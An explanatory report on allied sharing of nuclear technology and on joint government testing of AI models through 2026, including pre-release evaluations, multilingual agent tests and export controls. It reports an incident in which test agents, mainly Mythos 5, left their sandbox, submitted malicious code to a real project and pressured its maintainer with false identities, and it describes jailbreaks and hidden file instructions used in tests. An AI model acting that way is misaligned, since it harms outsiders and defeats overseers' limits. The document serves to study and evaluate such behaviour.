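The four governments extended these arrangements to plants in the United States through an agreement signed in Paris in 2011. American law classes some nuclear secrets as Restricted Data, which can include information produced by a foreign company's machines on American soil. Without an exception, European engineers might have been unable to read data about their own centrifuges. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012) gives them supervised access to this data but forbids anyone to pass it to a country outside the agreement. The United States may send the centrifuge technology back only to the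 countries that supplied it, and the agreement treats Britain, Germany and the Netherlands as one group and France separately. Urenco's existing plant in New Mexico stays under a 1992 agreement.

Sealed centrifuges let a company run a plant for decades without learning to build another. But the company depends on ETC, because its own engineers can't redesign a faulty machine or buy the same one elsewhere. The committee's unanimity rule protects the smallest member but also lets any member hold up the rest.

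### What Britain may do with Urenco's technology

These arrangements do not fully settle what a founding member may do with technology it can lawfully use. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help re-establish a supply of reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which Britain has not made since 1962.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains why the treaties could allow a British military fuel plant. The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for weapons, and it bars members without nuclear weapons from using the technology to make them. It also bans commercial use of the centrifuge outside the partnership. Britain already has nuclear weapons, and a military fuel plant would not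 be commercial. The panel concludes that Britain could build a separate plant, although its partners would be unlikely to approve military production at Urenco's existing British site.

Article IX of the Treaty of Cardiff may be an additional obstacle, although the panel sees none in the treaty. The article bars the four governments from using information transferred under the treaty for anything except the collaboration, unless they agree otherwise. This might not affect a British plant if Britain needed only ETC's finished machines and not its information.

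The partners' more practical protection is the ownership of ETC. Urenco and the French company Orano, which now holds Areva's half, have an equal say, so the Netherlands, Germany or France could try to block a sale by instructing its representatives how to vote. The Dutch government told its parliament that Britain had reserved the right, when Urenco began, to use the technology for national defence, and that the company was obliged to cooperate. It is unclear whether anyone wrote that reservation down. Germany had made no public statement when the panel published its analysis in July, and the panel expected the project to go ahead. A decision about military use of a shared technology could therefore be made as an internal company matter, with little public scrutiny.

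### The sealed reactors for AUKUS submarines

Australia is to get its submarine reactors on similar terms. Under an agreement the three AUKUS governments signed in August 2024, the United States and Britain would supply the reactors as complete, welded power units with the fuel already inside. The fuel should last the submarine's whole life, so the Australian navy would never need to open the reactor to refuel it.

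The seal hides the design of the reactor core, one of the most closely guarded parts of a submarine. It also protects the uranium, which is enriched highly enough for use in a bomb. According to the three governments, removing the fuel would be extremely difficult and would leave the submarine unable to operate. Australia would then have to process the fuel chemically before it could be used in a weapon, and it has promised not to build the plants to do so.

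Submarine crews still have to understand their reactor well enough to know what to do if, for example, a pump fails underwater, and Australia's naval nuclear safety regulator needs evidence that the equipment is safe. The agreement therefore also allows the United States and Britain to share naval reactor information with Australia, which the AUKUS export exemption does not cover. Australian sailors have also been training at American nuclear schools.

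Australia takes on heavy obligations in return for limited access. It must manage the spent fuel from retired submarines and compensate its suppliers for losses from nuclear risks. It would depend on engineers from the supplying country to deal with a fault inside the core. Any of the three governments can leave the agreement on a year's notice. If a supplier left, Australia could still sail the submarines it had in service, but it would be in much the same position as an air force flying F-35s without American support.

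Sealing the reactor also makes it harder to check that nobody has diverted the fuel. Australia has no nuclear weapons and has accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to show that it isn't making any. Inspectors normally measure nuclear material themselves, but the reactor's suppliers won't want them to learn the core's design, so Australia and the agency need special arrangements that satisfy the inspectors without revealing the design.

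### Teutates: shared machines, separate experiments

Britain and France share some of their most expensive nuclear weapons equipment while keeping their warheads secret from each other. Neither country tests weapons with nuclear explosions any more, but both need to know whether ageing or redesigned warheads would work. Their scientists instead run hydrodynamic experiments, which do not produce a nuclear explosion. They use conventional explosives to crush materials at enormous pressure and take X-ray images as the metal begins to flow like a liquid.

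A treaty signed in November 2010 created Teutates, a joint programme for this work. The experiments take place at Epure, a facility at Valduc in Burgundy. A second centre, at Aldermaston in England, develops better X-ray machines and detectors. The two countries share the building, the X-ray machines and much of the cost.

A British team brings its own test assembly to Valduc, prepares it in an area closed to the French, images it with the shared machines and keeps the results. French teams run their own experiments the same way. Specialists from both countries can therefore improve an X-ray source together without knowing what the other country will image with it.

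This works because the machine is useful to both countries but does not contain a warhead design. But people who help run a shared facility will still know roughly how often the other country uses it, and they might infer from a burst of activity or an unusual camera setting what that country's scientists are worried about.

To save money, Britain dropped plans for a similar facility at Aldermaston, so it now depends on access to a French military site to do this work at full scale. The treaty is meant to last 50 years, which gives Britain some protection, but a serious quarrel could still interrupt Britain's programme. The separation also protects US nuclear secrets, which Britain holds but has no right to show to France.

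### How Britain and Norway would check a warhead

Sometimes a partner needs to learn one fact about an object it may not see. Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007, hoping to make future disarmament treaties easier to verify. Suppose a country promises to dismantle a warhead and shows foreign inspectors a closed container. The inspectors want evidence that it holds a warhead and not scrap metal. The owner can't open it without revealing the design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids a nuclear power to help a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, acquire them.

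Plutonium gives off gamma rays that a detector can measure from outside its container. Each kind of plutonium emits them at characteristic energies, so a good detector can identify what is inside. The full measurement, called a spectrum, could also reveal how much plutonium there is and what surrounds it. An information barrier is a device that takes this measurement, checks it against an agreed test and shows only whether the object passed.

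An inspection would go roughly as follows:

1. The two countries agree on a question, such as whether the container holds weapons-grade plutonium. This material is mostly plutonium-239, with less than about 7 per cent plutonium-240.
2. Their engineers design the device together, using simple parts that both sides can examine. It has no network connection and stores nothing after the measurement.
3. They build several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the inspection and take some of the others home to dismantle.
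4. Both sides test the chosen device on materials that are not secret. It should show a green light for a suitable sample and a red one for an unsuitable sample or an empty box.
5. The owner's staff place the container in front of the detector. The device counts the gamma rays at each energy, but nobody sees the counts.
6. The software calculates the proportion of the two kinds of plutonium. One established method uses two neighbouring peaks in the spectrum, at about 642 and 646 kiloelectronvolts (a unit of energy). In simplified form, R = k × (C642 ÷ C646), where R is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, C642 and C646 are the counts in each peak, and k is a constant based on known rates of decay and the detector's response.
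7. If both peaks are present and R is below the agreed limit, the light turns green. The device then erases the spectrum.
8. The inspectors seal the container so that nobody can swap its contents before dismantling. The owner keeps the device, in case some trace of the measurement remains inside.

Both sides have to trust the device because each could use it to cheat. A device built by the owner alone might show green for anything, and one built by the inspectors alone might secretly record the spectrum. To settle their doubts, the inspectors need to examine identical copies that have never been near a real warhead, because the owner can't let them take away equipment that has measured one. Testers who run their own software on an AI company's computers face a related problem.

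The random choice makes cheating risky but not impossible. Suppose the inspectors use one of ten copies and dismantle five others. If the owner has altered one copy, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors will use it and a 50 per cent chance that they will find it. If the owner has altered three, the chance that the inspectors use one and find neither of the others falls to 5 per cent. These odds assume that the inspectors can recognise an alteration, which is far from certain with modern electronics, because a tiny change inside a chip could escape a careful examination. The designers therefore had good reason to prefer simple components.

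Britain and Norway tested an early version in Norway in June 2009. They swapped their real roles, with Norway playing a nuclear power and British inspectors representing a country without nuclear weapons. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt-60, so they could practise without using plutonium or exposing secrets. The device checked for the cobalt while the inspectors used seals and cameras to keep track of the containers. Later work adapted the design to plutonium.

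A green light would show that the container holds the right kind of plutonium, but a plain lump of the metal would pass the same test. Inspectors would therefore need other evidence too, such as records showing that the container came directly from a missile. They also can't look at the data again if the measurement raises an unexpected question, and a new test requires negotiating and building another device.

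### Full exchange under the 1958 agreement

Britain and the United States share far more nuclear information than a pass-or-fail result. Their scientists developed the atomic bomb together during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress largely ended the exchange of nuclear information. Americans became even more wary of sharing in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Britain, was convicted of passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain then built its own atomic bomb and successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

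Congress changed the law the following year to permit exchanges about weapon design, but only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" of its own. Only Britain met that standard, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. Within a few years Britain was making its own version of an American hydrogen bomb.

Much of the exchange takes place in joint working groups, where scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories discuss subjects such as explosives, warhead materials and computer modelling. They can compare results, visit each other's sites and ask follow-up questions, which the British and French teams at Valduc can't do about each other's warheads. If one laboratory's calculations are wrong, scientists who have worked independently on the same problem have a good chance of noticing.

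The agreement lets each country withhold weapons information that it judges unnecessary for improving the other's design work, and the recipient can't pass what it receives to a third country without consent. The two governments protect their secrets mainly by vetting people and restricting who attends meetings. This is riskier than using a sealed unit, since one disloyal scientist in either country could expose both countries' secrets. Each government accepts that risk partly because the other has something to offer in return and already knew how to build such weapons, so it learns much less from the exchange than a newcomer would.

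The two countries are less equal in materials than in knowledge. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the United States has been Britain's only source of highly enriched uranium since British production stopped in 1962. The Mutual Defence Agreement, most recently amended in 2024, allows these transfers, but the United States has not made highly enriched uranium since 1992 and supplies its own navy from a stockpile. The panel believes that Britain decided to produce its own again, and so made its request to Urenco, because of doubts about future American supplies.

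## What allied governments have tested together so far

Allied governments are publicly known to have worked on AI models together in three ways, all more limited than the exchange between British and American weapons scientists under the 1958 agreement. They are easy to confuse because all three can pass as joint testing. In 2023 the AUKUS countries exchanged military AI models and used them on each other's drones, which is closer to weapons co-development than to safety testing. In 2024 the American and British institutes examined the same companies' models before release. From that year on, members of the Network ran agreed tests on models that were already available.

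| | Unreleased models | Released models | Military models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | US–UK tests, 2024 | Network exercises, 2024–2025 | AUKUS trial, 2023 |
| Supplier | The developer, voluntarily | Developers, through open weights or an existing service | The three countries' own teams |
| Testers' access | Query access for a limited period | Weights of open models, queries to closed ones | Models they could run on their own drones |
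| Publisher | Both institutes, after showing the developer their findings | The participants together | The defence ministries |

### Two governments and one unreleased model

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (now CAISI and UK AISI) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" of the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of the strength of its safeguards. Each institute designed and ran its own tests, and both compared the new model with three earlier ones.

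The two teams got different results when they tested the new model's hacking ability. The American team used 40 publicly available challenges, of which the new model solved 32.5 per cent and the best earlier model 35 per cent. The British team used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately. On those at "apprentice" level, the new model solved 36 per cent and the best earlier model 29 per cent. Small differences like these may be due to chance, and nobody outside the British institute can examine its private challenges to find out why the results differed.

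The American institute tried published jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The British institute used both published jailbreaks and its own, and found that it could also routinely get past the safeguards.

In biology, the American testers found that the model usually scored well below human experts on multiple-choice questions about research tasks. When they gave it specialist biology software, its scores improved and sometimes exceeded the experts' scores. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings from this test or the next joint one. Each government could therefore decide for itself what was too sensitive to release, even in a joint report.

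The next test covered o1, an OpenAI model released on 5 December 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the American institute had help with hacking from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and with biology from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. Government testers can get help from experts at these agencies more easily than a company can, but this help also meant that staff from an intelligence agency read transcripts from a private company's unreleased product.

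To get a fair result for o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first ran draft tests on a set of practice tasks and read the transcripts to see why the model had failed. They then adjusted the instructions and software tools, ran the full tests, returned to the practice tasks to deal with the remaining faults, and ran everything again. This process was especially important because the early version of o1 often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its answers.

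The American team gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 public challenges, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. This measure, called Pass@10, can give a much higher score than a single attempt. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so a task it solves one time in ten would count as solved about 65 per cent of the time. This is a sensible way to measure hacking, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't.

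By this measure, o1 solved 45 per cent of the challenges and the best earlier model solved 35 per cent. On single attempts, the averages were 35 and 30 per cent. The o1 model solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. But with only 40 tasks, the institutes' formula gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points for the 45 per cent score, so the true size of o1's lead is uncertain.

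The published accounts of the British results differ. NIST reports that o1 solved 36 per cent of the apprentice-level challenges and the best earlier model solved 46 per cent, whereas the technical report gives 46 per cent for both.

Both institutes showed the developers their findings before release. They published their report on Claude four weeks after the model's release and their report on o1 after 13 days. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' work in its own safety report on o1 but did not include their results. The institutes warned readers not to treat their findings as evidence that o1 was safe to release. They had tested a version without all of its final safeguards, for a short time and in only a few areas.

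### Testing safeguards and agents in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the two institutes did more work on finding weaknesses that developers could fix, especially in agents, AI systems that can use software and take a series of actions for their user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work as a voluntary collaboration. NIST says CAISI completed its research on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in partnership with UK AISI, and refers readers to the companies' websites for details of the resulting improvements.

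One product they examined was ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites on a user's behalf. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first thought some newly discovered vulnerabilities were "useless" to an attacker because of other protections. The researchers then combined these vulnerabilities with a known method of hijacking agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. Testers who had only listed the individual flaws might have missed the danger.

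UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and test models without the usual protections. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI also let the institute see ChatGPT Agent's internal reasoning, and testers found seven "universal" exploits, meaning ones that work against many different forbidden requests. Before launching the product, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that testers had reported.

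The testers had deeper access than in the o1 test, and the developer acted on what they found. But the main public accounts came from the companies, which had an interest in describing problems they had already solved, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the testers had found other problems. A government that wants to inform the public as well as help the developer would need to agree with the developer on its right to publish before the work begins.

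UK AISI has also tested unreleased models without the Americans. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of several models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, that found no confirmed sabotage. The institute published these results itself. However, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without letting the institute test it first.

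### Running the same test in several countries

The Network's exercises avoided most of these problems because the models were already available. In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with publicly released weights. They wanted to find out whether three teams running the same test on the same model would get the same score.

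Their specialists met every week and recorded the settings they used. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results for two public tests, one of school mathematics and one of reading comprehension:

| Institute | Mathematics, correct answers | Reading, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
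| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The mathematics scores at first differed by more than six percentage points. The three teams shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the differences to two settings, which controlled how the software picked out the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write. After the correction, Singapore's score for the unchanged model was almost the same as the American one.

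Both teams measured reading with the F1 score, which is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and R is recall (how much of the right answer the model includes). Their scores differed because they had deliberately used different instructions. The American team spent longer refining its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and it scored more than nine points higher than the British team. A country that reported only its own figure could easily mistake a difference in effort for a difference between models.

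The teams could solve the mathematics problem quickly because neither the questions nor the model was secret. Comparing the British and American hacking scores for Claude in the same way would have required sharing the British institute's private challenges and transcripts from an unreleased model.

The US institute also tested Llama on general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, which have less training text. But the American team had given it worked examples only in English, and members thought native speakers could design a fairer test.

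The second exercise, published in February 2025, addressed this problem. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with help from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. Australia brought in researchers from five outside organisations, which is much easier to arrange when the model is already public.

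This time the participants checked whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its grades. Pass rates reached about 99 per cent at best in these tests of ordinary conversation, but fell sharply when the Network tested agents.

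### What the agent tests found

The third exercise, in July 2025, had two parts. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led tests of hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants. The United States is not among them, although its companies make most of the leading models.

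The fraud and leakage tests contained 158 tasks in English, half for each risk, and the participants translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others looked innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's private data or money elsewhere. In a third group, the user's request was careless or unclear, and the safe response was to ask a question or leave out a password.

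All the software tools were simulated. An agent that tried to send money received a realistic reply, but no money moved. Simulating the tools made the tests less lifelike but avoided unexpected effects on real people.

Singapore ran the tests, while France and Kenya contributed tasks and tools. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea translated the material into their languages and judged the responses. Translation raised new problems because an agent's tools are computer code, and the teams had to decide whether to translate the tools' names. A country without a leading AI company could contribute substantially to this kind of work.

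The agents passed about 40 per cent of the tasks in English, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. On average, the agents were slightly safer in English than in the other languages, but this did not hold for every model or type of task.

The agents did not necessarily do something dangerous in the other 60 per cent of cases, because under the rules set out by Seah and colleagues, an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. The participants recognised that future tests should do more to separate incompetence from unsafe behaviour. The results are also only loosely comparable with the 99 per cent recorded in February, because both the models and the topics had changed.

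The two AI models used as judges were unreliable. One disagreed with human judges in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and they were too lenient in most languages. If an automated judge makes more mistakes in one language than another, an apparent difference in the agent's safety may be a difference in grading. Network members therefore still need people who speak each language to read the transcripts.

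The hacking tests used two more models, both open-source. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and colleagues in Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts. Each team started from the same settings, then changed some to see the effect. Doubling the text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random lowered one model's score but barely affected the other's. In 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, the agents had run into faults in the test computers, so their scores may have been too low.

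The participants published the results without naming the models, which suited an exercise meant to improve methods rather than rank products. But a company choosing an agent couldn't tell from the results which one failed most often.

### What the Network agreed in 2026

The Network's February 2026 statement on good practice included many of these lessons. The AI Security Institute says members agreed that evaluators should report each test separately, explain the main findings in language non-specialists can follow, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not agreed how strict a common report template should be, or how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

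American officials described the Network in more political terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests there. Countries with different aims can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error, but these aims could make it harder to agree on which models to test or whom to tell about the results.

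The Network completed its first guidance document in July, when members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers the settings and scoring rules that evaluators need to match to compare results, how to bring out a model's best performance, and how to keep proper logs. Differences in these areas had separated Singapore's mathematics score from the other two in 2024.

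Three members published answers to the open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to build realistic tests of whole systems. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision a test is meant to inform, and to run quick checks before detailed ones. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding dangerous test material and details of jailbreaks.

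The Canadian proposal is a sensible rule for what to publish, but governments also have to decide what to tell each other in private.

### Britain and Canada's agreement

On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes and promised to improve how they exchange information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) also describes plans for regular discussions of new risks and for security standards that work in both countries.

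Five Eyes channels have an advantage because both governments already trust them with classified information. But six of the Network's ten members, including the European Union, are outside the Five Eyes. Japan or France could receive a warning only by another route, even if they had helped design the test that led to it.

The two governments promised much less on testing. They will explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities", but they named no model, date or budget. They announced no arrangement with a developer, so if an American company declined to give UK AISI a model, an agreement with Canada would not provide it.

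### The AUKUS exchange of military models

The AUKUS countries had gone much further in sharing models, because the models were their own. In April 2023, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory organised a joint trial at Upavon, an airfield in southern England, where drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked together to find and track military targets. More than 70 military and civilian personnel and contractors attended, according to Defence Connect's *UK hosts first AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*.

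Forces News reported that the teams developed machine-learning models together and quickly updated them to recognise new targets. They also retrained models while the drones were in the air. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) says the partners exchanged AI models and used them on each other's uncrewed aircraft.

Exchanging these models was easier than sharing a frontier model would be. They only recognise vehicles, so stealing one would not give the thief a general-purpose system worth billions of dollars. An enemy that obtained one could still learn which targets an ally's sensors recognise and look for ways to fool the model.

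The defence ministries announced these achievements a month later and called several of them world firsts. Their announcements showed that the equipment could work together, but did not include detailed results like those the institutes published for o1. The trial is therefore better evidence that allies can share and alter a military model than that they can agree on when the altered version is safe to use. Retraining in flight makes such agreement harder, because a new version may be ready within minutes, whereas certifying a change to an aircraft's software usually takes months.

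### When UK AISI's test affected outsiders

In July 2026, UK AISI was running a test on its own to compare two simulated computer networks by asking AI agents to break into them and find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet who had nothing to do with the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

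Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had run 43 times, and the tenth involved an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

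UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which the companies let it do because they trusted it as a testing partner. These conditions were common in such tests. They help to show what a model can do at its most dangerous, but the tester has to make sure the model can't attack anyone outside the test.

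The institute accepted part of the blame. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable by the permitted route. The mistake doesn't fully explain why agents broke the limits, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed.

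The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. UK AISI told the software platform involved and published its first report on 4 August. By comparison, the Dutch government took four years to give Britain a full report on Khan.

The institute and Anthropic then investigated why the model behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. They took the model's summary of its earlier work and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful.

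After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models they tested also often attacked when they answered that it would cause harm, although the size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

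A tester can't assume that a model will respect a task's limits just because it can state them correctly. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that the test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day.

The two organisations also had to agree on who could read the records. Järviniemi and colleagues say that a few researchers on each side saw the full transcripts, while a larger group worked from versions with sensitive details removed. UK AISI is giving the records to METR, an independent testing organisation, for a separate review. Two governments could use similar terms after a joint test, though they would have to decide whether staff from a third country could see the full transcripts.

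The incident gives developers and allied governments a good reason to ask how a tester will contain a model before they share it. A developer that would rather avoid scrutiny could also use the incident as an excuse to refuse access. In response, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and brought in Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to help improve its security. UK AISI also limited internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

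## How Washington restricted allied access to AI models in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice restricted UK AISI's access to models for testing. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners everywhere from using Anthropic's two newest models without a licence. The order lasted 18 days. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The White House had reportedly dropped that request by 11 October.

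### The June executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the US government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the review period was reportedly 90 days until lobbyists got it shortened.

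The order does not mention allied governments. At best, UK AISI could be one of the "other trusted partners" if the developer and Washington selected it, and it would then get access up to 30 days after the American testers. In 2024, the British and American institutes both tested Claude and o1 before release. A developer could still offer a model to both institutes at once, because the review is voluntary and the order rules out its own use to create compulsory licences. But a company that wanted to follow the order would go to Washington first.

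RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls this a "preview before the preview". It accepts that governments can have good reasons to see a model early, and notes that the EU's AI Act also lets officials evaluate models and require access. But the EU's powers are in a published law, whereas the American threshold is classified, so an ally can't check why a model falls under it. The United States has a good reason to examine a powerful hacking model early, since its own networks are obvious targets, but that doesn't explain why British testers should have to wait until the Americans have finished.

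### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites Anthropic's statement that it had spent thousands of hours working with the US government, UK AISI and private testers to attack the safeguards. The think tank CEPA also says the US and UK governments reviewed Fable 5 before its launch.

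On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before the company could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in America as well as UK AISI in London.

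Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The Commerce Department had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for this one:

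- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The EAR, the rules for civilian items with military uses, allow a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground is a poor fit for the order because Britain and Canada are not among those countries. Mayer Brown says using this ground to restrict every foreigner was unprecedented. The AUKUS exemption did not help Britain because it applies to military items under the ITAR.

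Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. HSF Kramer adds that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it collects that data, it may be able to comply with a future order by cutting off only foreign users.

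### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order was legally doubtful because most of the people it affected never receive the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that export law applies most easily to a model's weights. But the weights stay on Anthropic's computers when a customer sends a question, so controlling them would restrict the company's foreign staff but not ordinary users. The government needs a broader legal theory to stop those users.

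One possibility is that the model's answers are controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a working plan for a cyberattack might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and specified no dangerous outputs.

The other theory is that letting someone use a model is an export, even if the user receives no files. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

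Commerce could reply that query access lets a rival copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's runnable form as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility is too remote to count, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying Fable through a few questions should count.

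Allied testers do most of their work through query access, so if Commerce is right, British officials may need an American licence even to ask a model questions. A US court may eventually have to decide the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded its legal authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later.

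### The argument over Fable's safeguards

The government acted after Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, reported a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the government's position, as Rozenshtein reports. A US official gave further reasons to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Their case went roughly as follows:

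1. A highly credible company, trusted by both the government and Anthropic, had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards.
2. This gave them something dangerous. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".
3. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused.
4. The US national security agencies needed time, perhaps a few weeks, to strengthen their own systems against such a model.
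5. Access therefore had to stop in the meantime, and export control was a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic accepted that Amazon had found a jailbreak but denied that it was serious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it says Amazon got only requests of this kind past them. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

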